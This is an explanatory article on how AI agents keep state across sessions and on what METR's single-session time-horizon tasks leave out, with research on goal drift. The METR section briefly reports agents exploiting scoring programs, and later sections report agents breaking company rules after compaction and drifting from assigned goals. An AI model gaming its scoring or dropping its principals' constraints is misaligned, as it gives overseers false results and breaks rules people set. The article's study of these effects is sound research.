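# Memory, notes and handoffs: what single-session task horizons leave out about AI agents

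## Sessions, context windows and where an agent keeps its state

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. When the model outputs a command or a request to open a file, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent fixing a bug might run the program's tests, read the error, edit a file and run the tests again.

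The best-known measures of how long such agents can work use *single-session tasks*, which an agent starts and finishes in one go, without drawing on earlier work or passing anything on to later work. Researchers use the results to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which an agent's predicted success rate equals a stated value, usually 50%. Plenty of real work can't be finished in one go. People on a long project go home at night, switch to something else for a few days, hand over to a colleague, and use next year what they learned this year. Agents on long projects face similar situations, and face them sooner, because of how language models run.

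### What the model receives

A deployed language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input, and a call doesn't change them. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, describes each text request as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, programmers who build on the company's Claude models must by default send the full conversation so far with every new request, and the earlier replies attributed to Claude can be ones the programmers wrote themselves. The model's only record of its past is therefore the text that a person or program sends it.

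Both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version is in beta, and a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and longer if the programmer attaches them to a lasting conversation. This saves the programmer some bookkeeping, but the earlier text still counts as input to each new call, and OpenAI bills for it.

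The *harness*, also known as a scaffold, is the software that sends the model its prompt. It also gives the model its tools, runs the loop and controls what text the model sees. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes on permissions and the working folder, and finally the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds, and the prompt grows with each.

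The *context window* is the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at one time. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instructions, tool descriptions, messages and the contents of opened files all count towards the limit, as does the text the model then writes, including its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the latest Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and others have a window of 200,000. Input that exceeds the window returns an error.

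Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls material from its window less accurately as the window fills, even before it is full. This affects all models, though the decline is gentler in some. A bigger window therefore postpones the problem without removing it, and there is reason to leave out unneeded material even when everything would fit.

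### One session, several windows

A *session* is one continuous run of an agent from first instruction to final result. The context window can hold all of a short session but not all of a long one. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaces the conversation with a summary and continues, so Anthropic says that "a full context window doesn't end your session".

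The separation is clearest in the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. The service stores the session outside the harness as a log of every event, and the harness copies selected parts of the log into the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event.

The number of context windows a series of jobs takes depends partly on the system's design. *NavHarness* (2026) contrasts two ways of running an agent through a long series of navigation tasks. The first continues a single conversation. In the paper's illustration, this conversation fills a window of roughly a million tokens near the twentieth task, and the system then has to compress it. The second starts a new conversation for each task and keeps maps, task records and a handover note outside it. Its prompts peaked at about 20,000 tokens on average.

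Task length, context window size and long-term memory are separate things, though writers on agents often treat them as one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that a task can take many steps and still need little context if the harness keeps summarizing or discarding what came before. It also notes that an agent with a huge window has no real long-term memory if every session starts blank.

### Four places where information can last

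*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes a model's output X as following a probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the model's weights and C is the contents of the context window. The distribution depends on nothing else, so a file on a disk can affect the model's next step only if something copies its contents, or information about them, into C.

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, lists three kinds of memory for language models: the weights, the context window and external storage. For an agent that acts on files and databases, it helps to split external storage into records kept as memory and the things the agent changes as it works. Those things also carry information forward, whether or not anyone meant them as a record.

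| Place | Who writes to it | When the information disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, through training | When the developer retrains or retires the model |
| Current context | The user, the harness, the tools and the model | When the harness summarizes or clears the window, or the session ends |
| Environment (files, databases and other lasting surroundings) | The agent through its actions, and anyone else with access | When somebody overwrites or deletes it |
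| Persistent memory (a store outside the context that later sessions can read and change) | The agent, the harness or the user | When somebody edits or deletes the entry |

A week of an agent's work normally doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI, for example, does not train on what customers send through its programming interface unless they consent. *Route to Remember* (2026) tested weights as a place to keep memory by training facts about a user into a model. The model recalled recent facts well, but it lost facts as they aged and gave no sign when asked about one it had never been trained on. The proposed design therefore checks the model's answers against an ordinary text store.

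An agent's environment and its persistent memory can be hard to tell apart, since both may be text files on the same disk. Program code is there to run, while a memory file is there for a later session to read. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two memory files that Claude Code uses. The user writes standing instructions for a project in CLAUDE.md, and the agent uses MEMORY.md to save things it learns as it works. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. The rest stays on the disk until the agent opens the file.

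*Task state* is everything about unfinished work that affects what the agent should do next: progress, decisions, constraints, failed attempts and open questions. *Environment state* is the part of task state that earlier actions left in files, databases or other lasting surroundings. Task state includes more than most people would call memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts a half-completed purchase, a withdrawn permission and a calendar trigger that is about to fire as lasting state of this kind.

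### A project that takes a week

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing system to a new database, and the work takes the agent a week. By Monday evening it has converted six of forty tables. It first tried to copy everything at once, which failed on some malformed dates, and then switched to converting one table at a time. The head of finance told it in a chat message that morning never to renumber an invoice. Nobody has decided yet what to do about closed accounts.

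The six converted tables are environment state. The failed copy, the reason for going table by table, the rule about invoices and the undecided question so far exist only in the conversation. They can therefore be lost at any *boundary*, meaning any point where the earlier history stops being fully visible.

**Compaction.** On Tuesday the window fills up and the harness compacts it, replacing the long history with a shorter summary from which the agent continues. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the summary keeps the user's requests, important files with code excerpts, errors and their fixes, and pending work. It omits full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning. The harness reloads CLAUDE.md and the saved notes from disk, and Anthropic says it also rereads up to five files from the session, choosing the most recently changed.

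So the agent's context probably still includes the fact that the big copy failed. The invoice rule is less likely to still be there, since Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost. If someone had put the rule in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code would have reloaded it word for word. Claude Code keeps the original messages in a log on the user's machine, but they are no longer in the model's context.

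**Context reset.** On Wednesday the operator clears the window and restarts the agent. This *context reset* leaves no summary, only whatever files or notes remain. Engineers sometimes choose resets despite the lost context. Anthropic's engineers built them into one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit of its window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets were no longer useful.

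In the billing project, the agent still has the half-converted database, the code and its change history, CLAUDE.md and anything it happened to save in MEMORY.md. It can tell from the database that six tables are done, but without a note it would have to try the single big copy again to learn that it fails. If nobody wrote down the invoice rule, it is lost, and nothing in the files shows that it is missing.

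**Handoff to another model.** On Thursday a cheaper model takes over. A *handoff* passes unfinished work from one agent or model, the predecessor, to another, the successor. How much information the successor receives depends on the type of handoff. Anthropic lets Claude Code users switch models mid-session, and the successor then continues from a history it did not produce. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts in a separate context window, receives much less. According to Anthropic, it gets CLAUDE.md and a description of its task by default, but not the conversation or the main agent's saved notes.

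When work moves from one company's agent to another's, the conversation history usually doesn't transfer. Claude Code stores conversations in an internal format that Anthropic warns changes between versions. When Codex compacts a conversation, the result includes what Bolin describes as an opaque encrypted item, which another company's model can't use. The database and the code do transfer. Project instructions can too, because Claude Code can read AGENTS.md, a file that other programming agents use for the same purpose.

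**Interruption by other work.** On Friday something urgent comes up, and the billing work stops until the middle of the following week. If the operator then reopens the saved conversation, Claude Code restores the messages (or the last summary and everything after it), the model and the goal, according to Anthropic. The agent can see as much of the history as it could on Friday, so strictly speaking the interruption is not a boundary.

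The agent's working environment may have changed during the interruption, though. As Anthropic puts it in its documentation for programmers, "Sessions persist the conversation, not the filesystem". A colleague may have added a table over the weekend. A conversion job that was running in the background when the program closed has not restarted, and the agent finds only a note that the job didn't finish, so it has to check how far the job got. If the operator used the same conversation for the urgent work, or cleared it to make room, the interruption causes a compaction or a reset after all.

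Another practical problem is that the saved conversation stays on one machine by default. Anthropic lists ways to copy it to another machine, but notes that it is often more robust to put the important decisions and results into the prompt of a fresh session.

**A new session for a related task.** A month later the company wants its payroll system moved to the same database. The agent starts with an empty window and, if the model is the same, the same weights it had before the billing project. The finished billing code and the notes in persistent memory survive. But Claude Code files its automatic notes by project folder, according to Anthropic's account of its storage. If payroll is in another folder, a saved lesson about malformed dates doesn't load by itself, so someone has to know it exists and point the agent to it.

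A single-session task involves almost none of this. A long one may include a compaction, but no successor takes over, no colleague changes the database over a weekend, and there is no earlier project to learn from. This may matter little if a capable agent can reconstruct most of what it needs by reading the code and running the tests. Session boundaries would then only add some time, and the time horizon would apply to longer work roughly unchanged. The invoice rule is an exception, because even a capable agent cannot recover it from files that never contained it. Ding and colleagues make the related point that if an agent resets after every task, its tests cannot detect an action that is wrong only because of something left over from an earlier session. It remains open whether pursuing a goal over weeks needs abilities that one uninterrupted attempt does not test, and if so, how much of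 the failure on long work comes from lacking them.

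## What single-session horizon tasks measure

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant for real work. A manager can't tell from a 70% score on programming puzzles which jobs an agent could take over. A time horizon in working hours is easier to picture, but its meaning depends on whose hours METR counted and on what kind of task.

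### From timed humans to a curve

METR's original task set had to cover a huge range of difficulty because METR used it to compare recent models with ones from 2019 that could barely write a coherent paragraph. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest tasks were 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest were research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

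METR then hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. If three people finish in 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 4 × 8 × 16, which is 8 hours. The ordinary average would be 9 hours and 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took to check the task.

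To test an agent, METR's staff put a model into a harness, adjust the setup on a small practice set, and then run it six independent times on every task in a separate test set. Each run has token and time limits. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. It can be written as

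p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software looks for the h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are simply (h/t)^β.

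Take an imaginary agent for which the fit gives h = 8 hours and β = 2/3. On a one-hour task, the odds are 8^(2/3) = 4, or four successes to one failure, so the predicted success rate is 80%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
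| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, so a headline that leaves out the success rate could be off by a factor of eight.

The two horizons also come from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't separate measurements. If an agent gets better only at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has become no worse at short ones, as one of the main researchers behind the 2025 paper points out in a note METR published on the method's limits. An employer with little tolerance for mistakes would want a 99% horizon, but there isn't one. According to the same note, measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

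### Difficulty, not running time

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, expressed in the time a person would need, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours.

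METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that nobody can easily split up, so a long run doesn't prove a long horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row. These would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people or copies of a model could divide them up.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the falling curve reflects differences between tasks more than agents losing their way as the hours go by. When METR put that model's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If agents mainly failed by losing track at random moments, with the risk growing steadily as they worked,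 more of the tasks should have had mixed results.

Human time isn't a perfectly even scale of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In the refit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship is close to linear outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

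### Where the horizon stands now

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the 2025 paper.

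METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for strong models. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The horizon becomes very uncertain when a strong model fails so few of the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

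The November set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, though METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks make the measurements less dependent on answers that a program can check. As described, both test judgment, and neither requires an agent to pick up somebody else's unfinished work.

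The rapid growth in time horizons is much better established than the figure of 27 hours, which is best read as "roughly a few working days". In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

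### A newcomer's hours

METR's task lengths are based on professionals who know their field but have never seen the task before. METR chose this so that the comparison with agents, which also haven't seen the task, would be fair. According to its documentation, a two-hour task is best understood as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

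Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers of METR's own code repositories and outside contractors took to fix the same issues. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A job that takes a maintainer half an hour can therefore be a task of two and a half to nine hours on METR's scale. The comparison covered only a small set of issues in one organization's code, so the exact range may not hold elsewhere. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate of up to tenfold for a similar gap, between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field.

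If the 5-to-18 range did hold for the latest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of a maintainer's time. That would still be a lot of work to hand to a machine, but it is less than the three-plus days that someone might picture spending on a project they know well when they hear "27 hours".

For work that lasts weeks, the bigger problem may be that people don't stay newcomers. In the billing project, an employee who is new on Monday knows by Friday which tables have malformed dates, who in finance answers questions and why the big copy failed. Their tenth task on the project goes faster than their first. An agent that starts each session with an empty context window is a newcomer every time, unless it can recover what it knew from its notes or the files. METR's comparison is fairest on the first day and may become less fair each day after. On the other hand,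 an agent can read a whole codebase in minutes, so being new to a project may slow it down much less than it slows a person. METR's tasks can't show which effect is larger, because whoever attempts them, person or agent, is always new to the project.

### What the tasks leave out

A self-contained task removes interruption as well as familiarity. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit, and the files and systems around it mostly stay the same unless it changes them. Kwa and colleagues list these static surroundings among five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. No coworker adds a table over the weekend, for example, so the agent never has to check whether what it knew on Friday is still true.

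The other four differences are automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, few limits on resources and little punishment for mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses these differences to argue that the tasks are too unrealistic to support the conclusions people draw from them. The last difference matters more in long projects than it first appears. In a single attempt, an agent can often fix a mistake before anyone looks at the result, but on a real project somebody may have built on the mistake by the time the agent notices it.

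*Handoff* is also missing from these tasks. A METR task may include existing code, but it comes with complete instructions written for someone who has never seen it. A successor on a real project gets whatever the predecessor left, which may be misleading or out of date. The tasks also include no back-and-forth with a person. METR acknowledges in its note on limits that this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone for three years. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two cases.

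The fourth omission is *reuse*. METR runs each task six times, and an agent that remembered its first attempt might do better on the second. METR keeps the runs independent so that the six results are samples of the same ability. An employer, however, would expect a worker who solved the same kind of problem six times to get quicker.

Critics objected early on that these choices favour agents without long-term memory. To be usable as a test, a task has to fit into a set of instructions, start from scratch and end with a result that a program can score. An agent doesn't need to remember last week's work to do such a task, so it could keep improving on these tasks and still be unable to run a project for a month. METR also cautions in its documentation that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's daily work. The critics' argument suggests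 that the gap between measured horizons and ability on real work will grow with the length of the work, because long projects depend more on what happened earlier.

Forecasts depend on whether the penalty for missing context grows with the length of a project. If missing context made every horizon ten times shorter on real projects, the doubling time would stay the same, and at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on real projects would reach METR's current ones in about a year. If the penalty instead rises with project length, because there is more to remember and more chances to lose it, horizons on real projects would double more slowly than METR's, and the gap would widen as long as the penalty kept rising. The measurements described so far can't distinguish these cases, since none of them varies how much of an earlier session an agent can use.

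Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that real tasks come in bundles and are hard to hand over one at a time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly contrasts self-contained test tasks with real ones, which connect to other tasks and other people. Deciding what to do about closed accounts in the billing project might take ten minutes, but the right answer depends on what the auditors asked for last year, how the payroll system uses the same records and what the head of finance said on Monday. A manager who wrote all of that down for an agent would already have done most of the work.

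Real work is often hard to split into independent pieces and hard to separate from the work around it. METR's definition of a task covers only the first difficulty. An agent can't get through a long METR task by treating every step as a fresh problem, but the task as a whole is designed to stand alone. The bundling argument shows only that success on detached tasks is weak evidence about work that doesn't stand alone, not that agents fail at such work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Missing context is one of several possible reasons the figure isn't higher.

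### Memory within one attempt

METR's tasks do test memory to some extent. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complicated program, where fixing one fault exposes the next and the agent can make sense of the new fault only if it remembers its earlier attempts. An agent that forgets those attempts will end up repeating them. A long horizon therefore shows that an agent can keep track of failed attempts and partial results, at least while it can still see them.

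Once a run outgrows the context window, what the agent can still see depends on its harness. METR picks a harness for each model, and names ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex as examples. Claude Code and Codex compact long histories into summaries. ReAct is a general pattern of alternating between reasoning and acting, and only some implementations compact. If METR ran its longest tasks in a harness that compacts, some of its results may already include agents successfully continuing from a summary.

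METR's description of its method doesn't establish whether this happens. It mentions a token limit for each run but not its size, and it doesn't report which harness settings handled long histories or how many runs went past the end of a window. The time a task takes a human doesn't settle the question either. A 20-hour task could fit in one window if the agent writes the right code early, and a two-hour task could overflow it if the agent keeps printing huge log files. A million-token window has room for a lot of debugging before anything must be removed.

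When METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both, which gives a rough idea of how much the software around a model matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 and 270. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks they were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts. The differences were small compared with the uncertainty in each horizon. But METR wasn't trying to vary how the agents kept their history, so the comparison can't show whether a better summary or a separate notes file would have helped.

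A time horizon counts each run only as a success or a failure. If an agent fails a 20-hour debugging task because it lost a constraint when its history was summarized, the failure counts the same in METR's curve as if the agent had never understood the bug. To measure the effect of losing history, a researcher would have to give the same model the same long task with its full history, with a summary, and with only its notes, and compare the results.

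## When pursuing a goal requires memory

The more an agent can tell from what is in front of it, the less it is harmed by losing its history. A branch of mathematics from the 1950s makes this precise, and it applies equally to a language model agent, a robot, or a person with a filing cabinet.

### When the present is enough

A *Markov decision process* is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it can see completely. At each step, the agent observes the world's state s and chooses an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. What happens next depends only on s and a, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) needs only the present state. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) points out that the agent also needs to know the time if the probabilities change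 over time.

Chess requires little memory of earlier moves. Someone who takes over a game halfway can choose a good move by looking at the board, plus a few facts the board doesn't show, such as whether a king has already moved and so can no longer castle.

In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent doesn't see the state directly. After it takes action a and the state becomes s′, it gets an observation, o, with probability O(o | s′, a). Many states may produce the same observation, so the latest observation is often not enough to choose the next action well. The agent may need its whole history of actions and observations, which grows with every step.

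Fortunately, the agent can replace that history with a *belief state*. This is a list, b, that gives for each possible state s the probability b(s) that the world is in that state now, given everything the agent has done and observed. After each new action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)] / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of s′ before the agent looked. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which the agent was likely to see what it saw. P(o | b, a) is the overall chance of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

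The belief state is a *sufficient statistic*: an agent that chooses actions from the belief alone can do as well as one with the full history. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls it a lossless summary. Suppose two agents have reached the same belief through different histories. Their future rewards and observations depend on the current state of the world and on what they do next, and the agents agree on the probability of each possible state. Any plan therefore has the same expected reward for both. Updating the belief also requires only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can discard the older history.

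The formula also shows when memory is unnecessary. If an observation fits only one state, the new belief puts all its probability on that state, whatever the agent believed before. The more states an observation fits, the more the old belief matters. An agent needs memory to the extent that it cannot currently observe what matters for its next decisions.

This result assumes that the agent knows the probabilities T and O and wants the highest reward on average. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that the belief state no longer seems to be enough when risk also matters. For example, an agent that must not overspend may need to know how much it has already spent. Language models don't work through this formula, and nobody could list every possible state of a billing project. But the belief state is still a useful standard for notes and summaries. A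 summary is good enough if an agent acting on it would do as well as one with the full history.

### Ten folders

Suppose an agent is looking for a file that is equally likely to be in any of ten folders. It opens one folder at a time, and closed folders all look alike. At the start, it assigns each folder a probability of 1/10. If it opens one and the file isn't there, that folder's probability drops to zero and the other nine rise to 1/9 each. After it has opened k folders without finding the file, each unopened folder has a probability of 1/(10 − k).

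Suppose a file is in one of ten folders. An agent that keeps no record and picks a folder at random each time has a 1 in 10 chance on every check, so it needs 10 checks on average. An agent that remembers where it has looked is equally likely to find the file on any check from the first to the tenth, so it averages (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10, or 5.5 checks. An agent that remembers none of its checks but marks each folder it searches also averages 5.5, because it can pick an unmarked folder each time.

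| What the agent keeps | Average checks | Most checks it could need |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | No limit |
| Memory of the last five folders | 6.5 | No limit |
| Memory of every folder searched | 5.5 | 10 |
| No memory, but a mark on each searched folder | 5.5 | 10 |

The agent with no record has about a 12% chance of still searching after 20 checks. It would do even worse with a fixed rule, because it would see the same ten closed folders each time and always open the same one. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that, for agents without memory, choosing partly at random can work significantly better than a fixed rule. The paper also describes a task in which an agent shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point, and needs only a single bit stored outside itself to know which way to go.

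How much an agent has to remember also depends on how it searches. An agent that opens the folders in alphabetical order needs to remember only the last one it opened. But an agent that sometimes overlooks the file may have to search folders again. If it misses the file 20% of the time when it opens the right folder, then after one failed search, the folder it searched still has about a 2% chance of containing the file, against 11% for each of the others. To choose which folder to search again first, the agent needs to record how many times it has searched each one, not just which ones it has searched.

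Martin, Mince and colleagues proved a general version of the point about marks in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026). They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier, like a folded page corner that shows where a reader stopped. If a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from it without losing any information about what the agent will observe next.

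They then trained simple learning agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable numbers per action and the shortest path visible on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 numbers and no visible path. Because that path also showed the way to the goal, this comparison is weak evidence about an agent's own marks. Martin and colleagues also found that agents needed less internal capacity in another experiment, where the path formed as the agents moved. But the guarantee in their definition is hard to meet on a real project. If a colleague puts the file into a folder that the agent has already marked, the mark steers the agent away from the right place.

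### The goal, the progress and what came up on the way

An agent on a long project has to keep track of the goal, the progress so far, and the decisions and constraints that came up along the way. In the billing project, the operator knows the goal before the work starts and the goal's text doesn't grow, so the harness can put it in every prompt. Codex has a /goal command that keeps an objective active across turns, according to the blog post *Specification Drift and SLUMP* (2026).

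Progress changes with every step, so nobody can write it into the instructions in advance. Sometimes the environment records it, as the billing database does for the six converted tables. But a web page doesn't show that an agent has already read it, so losing its history should set back an agent that searches the web more than one that writes code.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that knew their goal but had to keep track of their progress. The agents had to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 matching items in a software project and submit each one once. In one of the two basic setups, GPT-5.4 reached the target in 17% of tasks, and two thirds of its submissions were duplicates. Stopping the agent from finishing early raised success only to 22%. With software that stored what the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen, success rose to 78% and the duplicates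 disappeared.

That software also filtered out duplicates and moved repeated searches on to new pages, so the improvement can't be credited to the record alone. However, GPT-5.4 still reached 72% with two general-purpose memory systems that made no such corrections. These systems hardly helped the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which completed 0 of 36 tasks with one and 2 of 36 with the other, so a model also has to be able to use what it has stored. Claude Code and Codex completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three out of nine in each condition at 100 items. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help, as it reminded the agent to keep count but didn't record the count.

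Decisions and constraints are the easiest to lose. The harness can repeat the rule about invoice numbers as easily as the goal, but only if someone recognizes on Monday that a remark in a chat will still matter on Wednesday. Models learn some constraints in training, but not ones like the invoice rule. In *Governance Decay* (2026), the rules that agents broke after compaction were mostly arbitrary company policies, and the agents largely kept to safety norms that the models follow anyway.

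### Whether a restated goal keeps its hold

A model that receives its goal in every prompt might still not follow it. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its original goal *goal drift*. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four then-current models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions at the start of the context, set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different stocks. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favored the other goal, but none ordered it to switch.

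Arike and colleagues compared each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

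In a harder version, the agents had instructions to pursue profit first, as a means of cutting emissions, and return to cutting them directly once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. But it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks left over from the profit phase. All four models drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

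Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the context. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the number of steps that depended on one another mattered more than distance in the text. Each doubling of these steps cut the odds of success by about a third when agents kept their normal history, and by half when the experimenters limited the context.

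Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with a strongly worded prompt and models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the older GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably within 30 quarters. Then they had the newer models continue from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, with the correct goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

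This effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where agents had to rank patients, only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off course after taking over from a drifting agent under pressure. Unclear instructions also explain some of the drift. GPT-5 mini struggled in the fund experiment until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

Models released in 2026 still sometimes break a rule they can repeat. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a lasting rule such as always answering in exactly three bullet points. After several more turns, they split the conversation into two copies, asking the next question in one and asking the model to state the rule in the other. In 88.6% of failures, the model could state the rule it had broken. But failures were uncommon, and more than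 half came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average success fell only from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth.

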